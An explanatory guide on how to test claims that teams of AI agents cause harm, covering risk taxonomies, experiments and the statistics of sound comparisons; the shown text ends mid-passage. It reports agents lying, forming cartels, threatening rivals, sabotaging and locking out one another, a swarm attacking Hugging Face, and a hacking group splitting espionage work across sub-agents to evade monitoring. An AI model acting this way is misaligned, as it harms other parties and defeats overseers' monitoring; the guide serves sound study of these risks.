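# How to test claims that teams of AI agents cause harm before policy is made on them

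## What is claimed about teams of AI agents, and what is disputed

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plans and takes actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a company database. A coding assistant that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is an agent, but a script that passes text through a model three times in a fixed order is not, because the model's output does not determine which step comes next. A multi-agent system, or team, is two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another.

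*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an everyday example of a team of agents with one owner. When a company hires someone, its human-resources agent processes the new employee and coordinates with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up payroll. The company configures all three and can switch any of them off. When agents have different owners, nobody has that control over all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If the user's neighbours have the same assistant, agents with different owners compete for the same tables.

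People build teams of AI agents because one model can take in only so much material and do only so much at once. Several agents can divide the work, specialise and check one another. People disagree about what other effects this has.

### Two lists of ways to fail

Much of the vocabulary comes from a February 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers. They sort failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

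Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. For example, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. Drivers in the two countries pull over to opposite sides of the road to let an emergency vehicle pass. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without that training. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. This definition is broad, since an outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues' evidence includes a benchmark in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models preserved the resource only 54% of the time. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, as when sellers who should compete keep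 prices high together.

Seven risk factors underlie these: private information, the structure of the network, selection pressures, feedback loops, trouble making credible commitments, goals or abilities that arise only in the group, and new openings for attackers.

The driving experiment, like the list it illustrates, shows how agents can fail but not how often real agents will. The researchers trained the agents to follow incompatible conventions, so the failure rate only measures how badly those conventions mix. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems. In *New Report*, the post that announced the taxonomy, the Cooperative AI Foundation also conceded that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged".

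Reid and colleagues start from a premise: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Taken literally this is modest. A single counterexample proves it, and it is compatible with most teams being safer than their members (the same authors note that several agents voting can correct one agent's mistake). What it rules out is a shortcut, namely testing each agent alone and then certifying the team. They name six ways in which the shortcut can go wrong:

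- Cascading reliability failures, where one agent's slip becomes the next agent's input. In their invented example a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a procurement agent orders materials for ten times the real demand.
- Inter-agent communication failures, where messages lose information, invite misreading or go round in loops.
- Monoculture collapse, where agents that run on similar models share a blind spot and fail on the same input together.
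- Conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors and their agreement passes for independent confirmation.
- Deficient theory of mind, where an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
- Mixed motive dynamics, where each agent pursues a sensible objective of its own and the organisation as a whole ends up worse off.

Most of these are failures of competence. Reid and colleagues chose this focus because they judged in 2025 that unreliable models posed a greater risk to organisations than deceptive ones. They left out agents with separate owners and did not assess how severe any failure would be.

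### Four claims that need separate evidence

The claim that agent teams cause harm can mean any of four things, and people can easily offer evidence for one in support of another. The new-hire team described above can illustrate all four.

| Claim | How it might look in the new-hire team | Main support today |
|---|---|---|
| The team does worse work | Payroll records contain more errors than one agent would have made | Experiment, with results in both directions |
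| The team fails to coordinate | IT and finance each wait for the other to confirm the start date | Experiment, and the study of failed runs |
| The team behaves worse | The agents circulate medical details that a single agent would have withheld | Experiment, plus a few incidents |
| The team destabilises something outside itself | Thousands of such teams swamp one bank's payment system on the same morning | Argument and simulation, plus events involving older software |

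Many experiments have measured the quality of work, and they do not support the general claim. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), holding prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on the last.

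The 70.0% figure comes from an arrangement that Kim and colleagues call "Independent", in which the agents work in isolation and the system pools their outputs at the end. Because these agents never affect one another, they cannot produce an interaction effect, which is the part of an outcome that disappears when the same agents are kept apart. The figure therefore provides little evidence about teams. The arrangements in which agents did communicate also lost on planning, by at least 39%, and those losses do bear on the claim. Other comparisons are also mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reports gains on some of its ten benchmarks and regressions on others. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues found that teams of coding agents finished sooner when the subtasks were independent and gained almost nothing when each subtask had to wait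 for another.

Much of the evidence on coordination comes from people reading the records of failed runs, a run being one complete execution of a system. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises the best-known case, in which Cemri and colleagues used more than 200 tasks to study seven frameworks for building teams and sorted the failures into fourteen types. In one breakdown, about 42% came from the specification and design of the system, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. These are shares of failures, so they do not give the chance that a team will fail. The same limit applies to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), whose taxonomy is based only on runs with wrong answers. It is also debatable whether the 42% counts as coordination failure, since an ambiguous role or a missing stopping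 rule is a mistake by whoever set up the team.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test. The company, which makes the Claude models, told groups of agents to build a fantasy game together over twelve hours. Eighty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code, but few reached the shared version.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on conduct. Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave twelve tasks, such as raising the profits of a regional bank, to both a single agent and an "AI organization" whose members had different roles. Each task involved an ethical problem. On average, the organisations did better on the business goal but adhered less closely to the developer's published rules of behaviour. The paper makes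 the "deliberately narrow" claim that realistic scenarios exist in which good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a team. It does not establish how often this happens in teams generally.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson discusses three incidents from the preceding year, including the July 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated through a message board, but nobody ran the same agents without it. Anderson grants that it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

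Evidence is weakest for the claim that teams of agents cause damage outside the team. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* (2026) describes work at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems that groups risks, such as echo chambers and the gradual decay of shared information, by the pattern of interaction behind them. The researchers drew these patterns from published literature and simulations, and they offer the scheme as a way to reason about risks before specific failures appear. Hammond and colleagues cite real events, including the 2010 Flash Crash in American share prices and the spread of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, but the software in those cases was much simpler than a language model. Anthropic ran something closer to a test, in which agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way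 to coordinate. The agents flooded the queue with automated requests, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. But the queue was part of the experiment, and no outside system was at risk.

### Where researchers disagree

Those who see interaction as a distinct source of risk argue that a team of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can each serve their owners faithfully and still come into conflict, because their owners' interests diverge. Anderson's clearest example is GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. The group split its campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate sub-agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign as a whole. This argument concerns what single-agent tests can reveal, and it would hold even if teams did no more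 harm on average than single agents. It is weaker on how much risk teams add. An attacker could presumably give the same pieces to one model in separate sessions, so the GTG-1002 case is better evidence against monitoring each piece separately than for a danger specific to teams of agents.

Others suspect that many findings reflect weak models, and some of Anthropic's own results support this. In one test, three copies of the same model had to rewrite a shared program, each in a different language, and did not know about one another at the start. Copies of every model tested soon turned to sabotage. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic also ran hidden-profile tasks, in which a group must make a decision when the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and facts held by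 single members favour the right one. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on other models.

Hammond and colleagues expected some of this. They predicted that miscoordination would ease as models improved, but that conflict and collusion might get worse because those problems come from the agents' goals. Cemri and colleagues were less hopeful about coordination. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better base models "will be insufficient", since capable members of a badly organised group can still fail. Their 2025 forecast predates all the models in Anthropic's tests, and the new results fit it only partly. Mythos 5 groups still scored well below a single agent with all the facts, which scored close to 100%. Some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

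Another complaint is that the tests are poorly designed. Kim and colleagues object that earlier studies compared arrangements that also differed in prompts, tools or budgets, and that most of them used one-shot questions, in which no agent has to act and then deal with the consequences. A test can also lead people to blame the team for behaviour that comes mainly from how one model was trained. Anderson recounts how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. The cartels did also require other agents to take part.

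A third camp doubts the benefits of teams. A team makes many calls to a model where a single agent may make one, so its lead may come from the extra attempts rather than from communication. A tougher comparison is self-consistency, a form of repeated sampling that takes the most common of several independent answers from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-read nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the team did no better than repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the nine are not a random sample, so 53 in 123 is not a reliable estimate of the rate across the field.

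The same paper gives a reason to expect the pattern on some tasks and not on others. If every agent sees the same material, messages between them cannot add information about the answer; they can only prompt more computation, which a single agent could also do. A team is more likely to help when its members hold different facts, when an outside check catches wrong edits, or when different models make different mistakes. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities fits this reasonably well. A swarm of coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by agents working separately, but it used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) and searched more code. Within the same code, the two methods found roughly the same number of vulnerabilities per token. They had only 12 finds in common, so the swarm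 was not just repeating the separate agents' work using more tokens.

This reasoning also applies to claims of harm. A swarm of 45 agents has far more chances to do damage than one agent, so anyone who counts bad outcomes without adjusting for this will blame the agents' interaction for harm that came from their number.

### Why the timing matters

Governments and companies have to act before researchers settle these questions. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) that it commissioned the Gradient report to give organisations practical guidance. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, by Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already acknowledges risks from interacting agents and sets out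 duties for providers. In *Before It's Too Late*, an essay from the peace-research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue that it may soon be too late to ensure responsible deployment.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Shen and colleagues published in April 2026 with main results from Claude Opus 4.1. By that August, the oldest models in Anthropic's game-building test were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and they coordinated worst. If officials based a duty to report sabotage between agents on Opus 4.6, it would target a conflict that nearly always ends in a truce when the agents run on Mythos 5. An exemption based on Mythos 5's truces would not account for the lockouts that come before some of them, and it would also cover any company still running Opus 4.6.

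## Stating the claim and planning a test that could refute it

The claim "agent teams are unsafe" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which teams, which tasks, or what the teams are compared with, so a believer can count any bad outcome as confirmation and a sceptic can dismiss it. "Our agent team is safe" has the same problem. Before running a test, a researcher has to rewrite the claim so that some possible result would count against it.

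### A claim in six parts

A testable claim specifies a system, a task, an arrangement to compare the team with (the comparator), an outcome, the size of effect that would matter, and the range of cases it covers. Suppose someone suspects that the agents in the new-hire team described earlier spread private information when they can talk to one another.

| Part | In the new-hire example |
|---|---|
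| System | A human-resources agent, an IT agent and a finance agent, all on one named model version with fixed prompts and tools, free to message one another |
| Task | Set up accounts, equipment and payroll for a fictional employee whose file contains a medical detail; each run uses a different file |
| Comparator | The same three agents with the same files and tools, but no messages |
| Outcome | Whether the medical detail appears in any email or order that leaves the company |
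| Size that would matter | A leak in 10 percentage points more of the runs |
| Range of application | Office jobs, this model version, this three-agent arrangement |

The test has to measure an outcome that both arrangements can produce. If the researcher counted messages between agents that mention the medical detail, the team without messages would always score zero, and the test could not refute the claim. The researcher therefore lets every agent open the full file and counts the medical detail only when it leaves the company. The team without messages also has to be able to finish the job, so a fixed form gives each agent the start date, salary and equipment list that it would otherwise have asked a colleague for.

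The threshold is 10 points because this company would pay someone to read outgoing mail if messaging exposed one more new hire in every ten. A hospital might set the threshold far lower.

The full hypothesis is that the share of runs in which the medical detail leaves the company is at least 10 percentage points higher when the three agents can message one another than when the same agents work without messages. The researcher estimates this difference and its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies below 10 points, the result refutes the claim. A defender may answer that a different model would have leaked more, but that is a new claim and needs its own test.

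### The interaction effect as a formula

The comparator in this example isolates the interaction effect. If Y is the outcome of one run (here 1 for a leak and 0 for none), the effect is the difference between two expected values:

$$\text{interaction effect} = E[Y \mid \text{agents interact}] - E[Y \mid \text{same agents, kept apart}]$$

If the connected team leaks in 20% of runs and the unconnected agents in 10%, the interaction effect is 10 points.

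Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) apply this subtraction in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They made eight copies of one Qwen3 model, gave half of them one private briefing on a budget decision and half another, and had them talk in two separate groups for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. They measured how far each copy's answers moved, summed over five traits. In the first of two scenarios, the answers moved by an average of 1.68 points with conversation and 0.76 without it, an interaction effect of 0.92. The effect was almost the same in the second scenario. This is a small shift, about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, but a gap at least this large would rarely occur by chance if there were no real effect (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039 in the two scenarios).

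Zheng and colleagues then added a control in which some copies spent the 30 rounds writing privately, with no partner but as many calls to the model as the talking copies made. The private writers' answers moved by 1.45 points, so about three quarters of the apparent interaction effect appeared without any interaction. The remaining 0.23 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14, and 0.39 in the second scenario). A test plan therefore has to specify what the separated agents do with the time and computation that the others spend talking, which is the problem of matched budgets.

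### No benefit, worse than an alternative, harmful

People often confuse three conclusions: that a team brings no benefit, that it is worse than some alternative, and that it causes harm. Suppose, with invented numbers for the new-hire team, that one agent doing the whole job leaks in 7% of runs. If three agents never communicate and each has an independent 7% chance of leaking, at least one leaks in about 20% of runs. If the connected team also leaks in 20%, it is worse than a single agent by 13 points, but its interaction effect is zero. Cutting the messages would not reduce leaks, but using fewer agents would. If the connected team leaks in only 12% of runs, perhaps because the agents catch some of one another's mistakes, then interaction prevents leaks, but the team is still worse than one agent.

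To show that a team brings no benefit, a researcher has to measure something the team is supposed to improve, such as payroll accuracy, and show that any gain is too small to matter. Failing to find a gain in a small study is not enough. Even a team that brings no benefit may do nothing worse than waste money. The 53 comparisons in which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found teams doing no better than repeated sampling are therefore evidence against a benefit, but they do not show whether the teams caused harm. A team can also bring a benefit while causing harm. The organisations that Shen and colleagues tested did better on the business goal while behaving worse.

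A test of a claim of harm must measure harm to somebody, and it must compare the team with an alternative that matches the alleged cause. If the claim is that communication between agents causes the harm, the test should compare the team with the same agents unable to communicate, and if the claim is that companies should not replace one agent with a team, it should compare the team with one agent.

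### Why the run is the unit of analysis

A run with 30 agents is one observation, not 30, because the agents can influence each other. If one agent copies the medical detail into a message to everyone and the other 29 repeat it, the researcher has observed one leak spreading. Treating each agent as a separate observation is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (a 2026 guide for engineers) describes the same mistake in network research, where someone simulates a network once, records a million data packets and reports a tiny margin of error. The simulation had one layout and one random starting point, so it amounts to one experiment. The guide recommends summarising each independent run by one number and calculating from those numbers.

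How much the mistake matters depends on how similar agents within a run are. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this: it is 0 if agents in the same run resemble one another no more than agents in different runs do, and 1 if they all behave identically. With m agents per run, the design effect gives the factor by which counting agents overstates the evidence:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

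With 20 runs of 30 agents each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 600 agents are equivalent to 600 / 15.5, or about 39, independent observations. Larger teams barely increase this number. With 300 agents in each of the 20 runs, it is still just under 40.

A correlation of 0.5 is high. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole classes to a treatment, puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between -0.079 and 0.129 for their eight-agent groups. At those values, counting agents as independent observations would have overstated the evidence by a factor of at most 1.9. At 0.129, the 600 agents above would be worth about 127 observations. The highest estimate came from agents that never talked, while the estimates for talking agents were -0.079 and 0.034. With five to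 eight runs per condition, these estimates are too rough to show whether conversation makes agents more alike. The better reason to count runs is that the experimenter switches messaging on or off for a whole run, and everything that happens afterwards in that run shares one history.

Some researchers lack the resources for many runs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used one simulation per condition for most of its tests and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the agents inside it. Such an interval reflects how much the agents differed within that run but does not show how much a second run might have differed from the first. Where the study did repeat a simulation, it resampled whole runs and then agents within them, which captures both kinds of variation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) avoided the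 problem by running its simulated web forum 30 times from different random starting points.

The unit of analysis can also be larger than a single run. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the unit is the model when a study compares several models. Two hundred runs on one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but they count as a single observation for a claim about language models in general.

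### How many runs a test needs

Suppose that the unconnected agents leak in 10% of runs and the researcher wants to notice if the connected team leaks in 20%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detect a real difference at least 80% of the time, a figure known as its power. These two conventions supply the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of runs in each arm (each side of the comparison):

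$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.80)}{(0.20 - 0.10)^2} \approx 196$$

So the test needs about 200 runs per arm, or 400 in all. With 20 runs per arm, the researcher would detect the doubling about one time in seven at best. With three per arm, detecting it can be impossible. Zheng and colleagues note that six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest p-value their exact test can return is 0.10, however large the effect.

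Rare harms require far more runs. By the same formula, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per arm. Differences between rates near 50% also require many runs, because outcomes vary most there. A table in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) lists 388 tasks per arm for telling a 50% success rate from 60%, and 1,565 for telling 50% from 55%.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. If both arms process the same 200 employee files, the researcher can compare them file by file, and differences in how tricky the files are cancel out. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's 388 tasks fall to 249 when both arms use the same ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, Miller (2024) calls this reduction in error "free" because it only requires keeping the records matched. In his example, where the two sets of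 scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance.

The researcher must also choose between more files and more runs on each file. Miller splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and differences between the model's answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the second part. In his example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and further repetition would soon stop helping. Running one employee file 200 times would therefore reveal little about how agents handle other files. Runs on the same file also resemble one another, so the researcher should treat them as a cluster, just like agents within a run. On one test Miller examined, which asks several questions about each passage of text, allowing for clusters made the standard error three times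 as large.

### What a null result can show

Suppose the connected team completes 100 runs and never leaks. Its true leak rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 3%, the team would complete 100 runs without a leak about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). This is the basis of the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects. Under this rule, if no events occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the limit for the same 100 runs rises to about 4.5%.

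Here too, n is the number of runs. If 20 runs of 30 agents each produce no leak, someone who counts 600 agents will claim a leak rate below 0.5%, but the data are compatible with a leak in up to about 14% of runs.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the safety of medical treatments, recommends that readers of a study reporting zero events ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of agents. If the leak detector searches for the exact name of an illness and misses half of all leaks because agents paraphrase, the upper limit on the leak rate after 100 runs with no detected leaks doubles to about 6%. And a run that ends after an hour cannot reveal harm that takes a week to build up.

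If a harm also happens without a team of AI agents, the test needs to compare results with and without the team. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected a few liver problems in any group of patients, so they added control groups and set a limit on how much worse the drug's results could be than the controls'.

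With a limit of this kind, a finding of no difference can count as evidence of safety. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that two arms are the same and check whether the data contradict this. A small study is less likely to detect a real difference, so anyone who wants to find none has an incentive to run one. In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the arms differ by at least a margin fixed beforehand, and conclude that they are equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. For safety claims, usually only one direction matters, and the one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test.

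Suppose the company wants to claim that messaging raises the leak rate by no more than 5 points. If the true rate is 10% both with and without messaging, the company needs about 450 runs in each arm for an 80% chance of proving the claim. With 200 runs in each arm, it would fail about half the time, even though the claim is true. This is hard on developers whose claims are true, but the alternative is to accept small studies as proof.

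The same intervals settle the original hypothesis. With 200 runs per arm, and leaks in 10% of the runs without messages, the possible results include these:

| Leak rate with messages | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Conclusion about the 10-point claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (-5.9 to 5.9) | Refuted |
| 15% | 5 (-1.5 to 11.5) | Unsettled, as is whether messages matter at all |
| 20% | 10 (3.1 to 16.9) | Messages raise leaks, perhaps by less than 10 points |
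| 28% | 18 (10.5 to 25.5) | Supported |

The 15% result is the one people misreport most often. An advocate of regulation can call it a 50% increase in leaks, and a vendor can call it no significant difference. Both descriptions are accurate, but the study has not answered the question.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists more than thirty choices open to researchers in experiments on AI agents, including the model, the wording of prompts, the treatment of refusals, and the number, roles and connections of the agents in a team. To show how much these choices matter, she tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, a well-known human bias. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the question and other details in reasonable ways. The results ranged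 from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could pick three of these models, report that all three behave like humans, and present the selection as a check on robustness.

Preregistration, or publishing the hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before seeing results, makes such a selection visible. For the new-hire test, the registered plan would contain the six parts of the hypothesis, the exact prompts and model version, the number of runs, the rule for handling runs that crash, and the analysis. Vaccaro's template also has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected result.

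Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as stand-ins for human subjects, doubt that registering a study in advance is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such cheap experiments make the problem worse, because without registration nothing discourages a researcher from trying versions until one works. A harder objection is that a researcher can finish the experiment first and register it afterwards. Her answer, that a public record makes lying riskier, seems weak. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a better one, which is to register the study now and run the confirming test on the next model to be released, chosen by a rule that an outsider could apply. Researchers cannot secretly try the test beforehand on a model that does not exist yet. The drawback is that a failed confirmation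 is ambiguous, since the first result may have been a fluke or the new model may behave differently.

Researchers can change their plans if they report the change. The plan for *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, a preregistered 2026 study of how a benchmark for agents can mislead, included an agent from a second vendor. In a pilot, the failure under study occurred in none of 120 episodes with that agent, so the researchers dropped the agent under a registered stopping rule and reported that this left the result unconfirmed on an independent model. Exploratory work is also legitimate if it is labelled as exploratory. The first of four studies in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which examines how safety instructions can backfire in groups of agents, was exploratory, and the researchers registered plans for the later ones.

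Registration also limits the number of outcomes. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated harms at the usual 5% level and none is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes real harms harder to detect. With five outcomes, telling a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 290 runs per arm instead of 200. A vendor could exploit this by adding irrelevant outcomes to a study until no harm passes the stricter threshold. Naming one primary outcome in advance and labeling the rest as secondary is better. Zheng and colleagues named the personality questionnaire as their primary outcome but did not register it, so readers have to trust that they chose it before seeing the results. Their two secondary measures responded to interaction in one scenario and not in the other. A claim that a team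 is safe on all 20 outcomes needs no correction, because the team must pass a non-inferiority test on every one.

### Measuring the noise before the effect

Two identical teams will not produce identical results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which tests a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, shows how easily this random variation can be mistaken for an effect. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that act only after another agent has ranked the diagnoses. Removing them could not affect the ranking, yet accuracy over 624 patients shifted by up to 2.4 points. Taken at face value, the largest shift would mean that the agent that writes up the results was making the diagnoses worse.

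Kaliyev and Maryanskyy based a protocol on this kind of accident. They had set out to test two ways for agents to share warnings about failed attempts. With "pull", an agent receives a summary of earlier failures at the start. With "intercept", the software warns an agent that is about to repeat a failed action. They compared both methods with no sharing on 100 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempting each task twice.

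On the first attempt there are no earlier failures to share, so neither mechanism can do anything, and any gap between the arrangements is noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the gap task by task, subtracting the tasks that only one arrangement solved from those that only the other solved. Then they repeated the whole exercise:

| Comparison on the first attempt | First round | Second round | Both rounds together (95% interval) |
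|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing minus intercept | +10 points | 0 | +5 (-2 to 12) |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 points | -3 | +7.5 (-1 to 15) |

The 18-point gap was statistically significant even after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons (p = 0.012), but it disappeared in the second round, and the researchers withdrew their explanation for it. If they had stopped after the first round, they could have published the gap as an advantage of one design over the other.

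On the second attempt, when the mechanisms could work, each of the three arrangements succeeded on 54% of tasks in the first round. Among tasks that had failed the first time, where a warning might help, both kinds of sharing did slightly worse than no sharing. But in each comparison, only 8 to 17 tasks had different outcomes under the two arrangements, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report "no detectable effect" and decline to call it a clean null.

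Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also list ten published designs for coordinating agents and find that seven report gains below 12 points, the upper end of their cleanest interval. This comparison deserves less weight than the rest. As they acknowledge, the ten results come from other models, tasks and measures. In two small checks of 30 tasks each, the noise was close to zero for airline tasks and as high as 20 points for a stronger model. The word "floor" is also misleading, because the noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows. When about 30% of tasks change their outcome between runs, chance alone will produce gaps of up to 11 points in either direction on 100 tasks. According to their table, about 1,000 paired tasks are enough to detect a gain of 5 points. Whether a published gain of 6 points can be distinguished from chance therefore depends on how many tasks were tested.

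Other measurements confirm that noise has to be measured separately in each study. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, success rates varied by only about 1 point across three runs of the full test. When a language model graded the same recordings three times, the grades varied by about the same amount. Chen and Qian (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that repeating a test of single models with identical settings changed the outcome on fewer than 3% of items. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced between 11 and 58 times as much variation. In the new-hire test, the researcher should therefore first compare repeated runs of the unconnected agents, using the same files and several wordings of the instructions. If the leak rate changes by 8 points when only the wording changes, a 10-point effect measured with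 a single wording may be due to that wording.

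## Choosing a fair comparison

A team of agents can look better or worse depending on what a researcher compares it with. The new-hire test compared the team with the same agents kept apart, because the claim being tested was about messages between agents. To test a claim about replacing a payroll clerk with a team, a researcher would need to compare the team with the clerk.

### Six comparators

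| Comparator | In the new-hire example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answering once | One agent handles the file in a single pass | Results change if the company swaps its quick single agent for a team |
| One agent with a longer budget | One agent may think for as long as all three together | Dividing the work helps or hurts, apart from any extra thinking |
| Several independent attempts and a vote | One agent works out the salary nine times, and the company uses the most common answer | Communication helps or hurts, apart from any extra attempts |
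| The best team member | The finance agent does the payroll alone | The team improves on its ablest member or drags it down |
| The same agents without communication | The three agents work from forms | Messages cause the difference |
| The process the team would replace | A clerk or an ordinary payroll program | People end up better or worse off after the switch |

Comparing a team with a single answer from one agent takes the least compute, but it is also the easiest comparison to misuse, because the team may win only through its extra attempts. A loss is more informative, since the team did worse despite having more to work with.

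The best team member is harder to beat than the average one. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. Their main score, F2, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone and Mistral Small scored 55.0. When the two discussed each answer until they agreed, they scored 75.0, which is above their average of 68.6 but 7 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. The same result could therefore be used to argue for or against teams. Researchers should also identify the best member beforehand on separate tasks, because the model that scores highest on the test itself probably had some luck, which makes the comparator too hard to beat.

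People often judge a team of agents without comparing it with the process it would replace, which implicitly holds the team to a standard of perfection. If the new-hire team leaks a medical detail in 12% of cases, that is bad, but it is still an improvement if the human office leaks one in 15%. Chen and colleagues list human scores next to those of the models. People averaged 89.4 over the three kinds of task (the paper's table prints this number in the wrong column), and the best pair of models averaged 86.3. The pair scored higher than people at finding faults in maths problems (90 to 85) but lower at checking facts (85 to 95). A publisher that replaced its fact-checkers with this pair would therefore miss more mistakes, even though the pair had a higher average than any model working alone in the study.

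### An apparent gain that becomes a loss

Much of the research on fair comparison concerns debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted the votes that the same agents would have cast before the debate began. They used teams of five on seven benchmarks, once with a small Qwen model and once with a small Llama model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the 14 results:

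| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent answering once | 0.670 |
| Five agents after two rounds of debate | 0.715 |
| A vote over the five first answers | 0.747 |

Compared with one agent, debate gained 4.5 points. But voting alone gained 7.6 points, and the debate then lost 3.1 of them (he calculated the differences before rounding):

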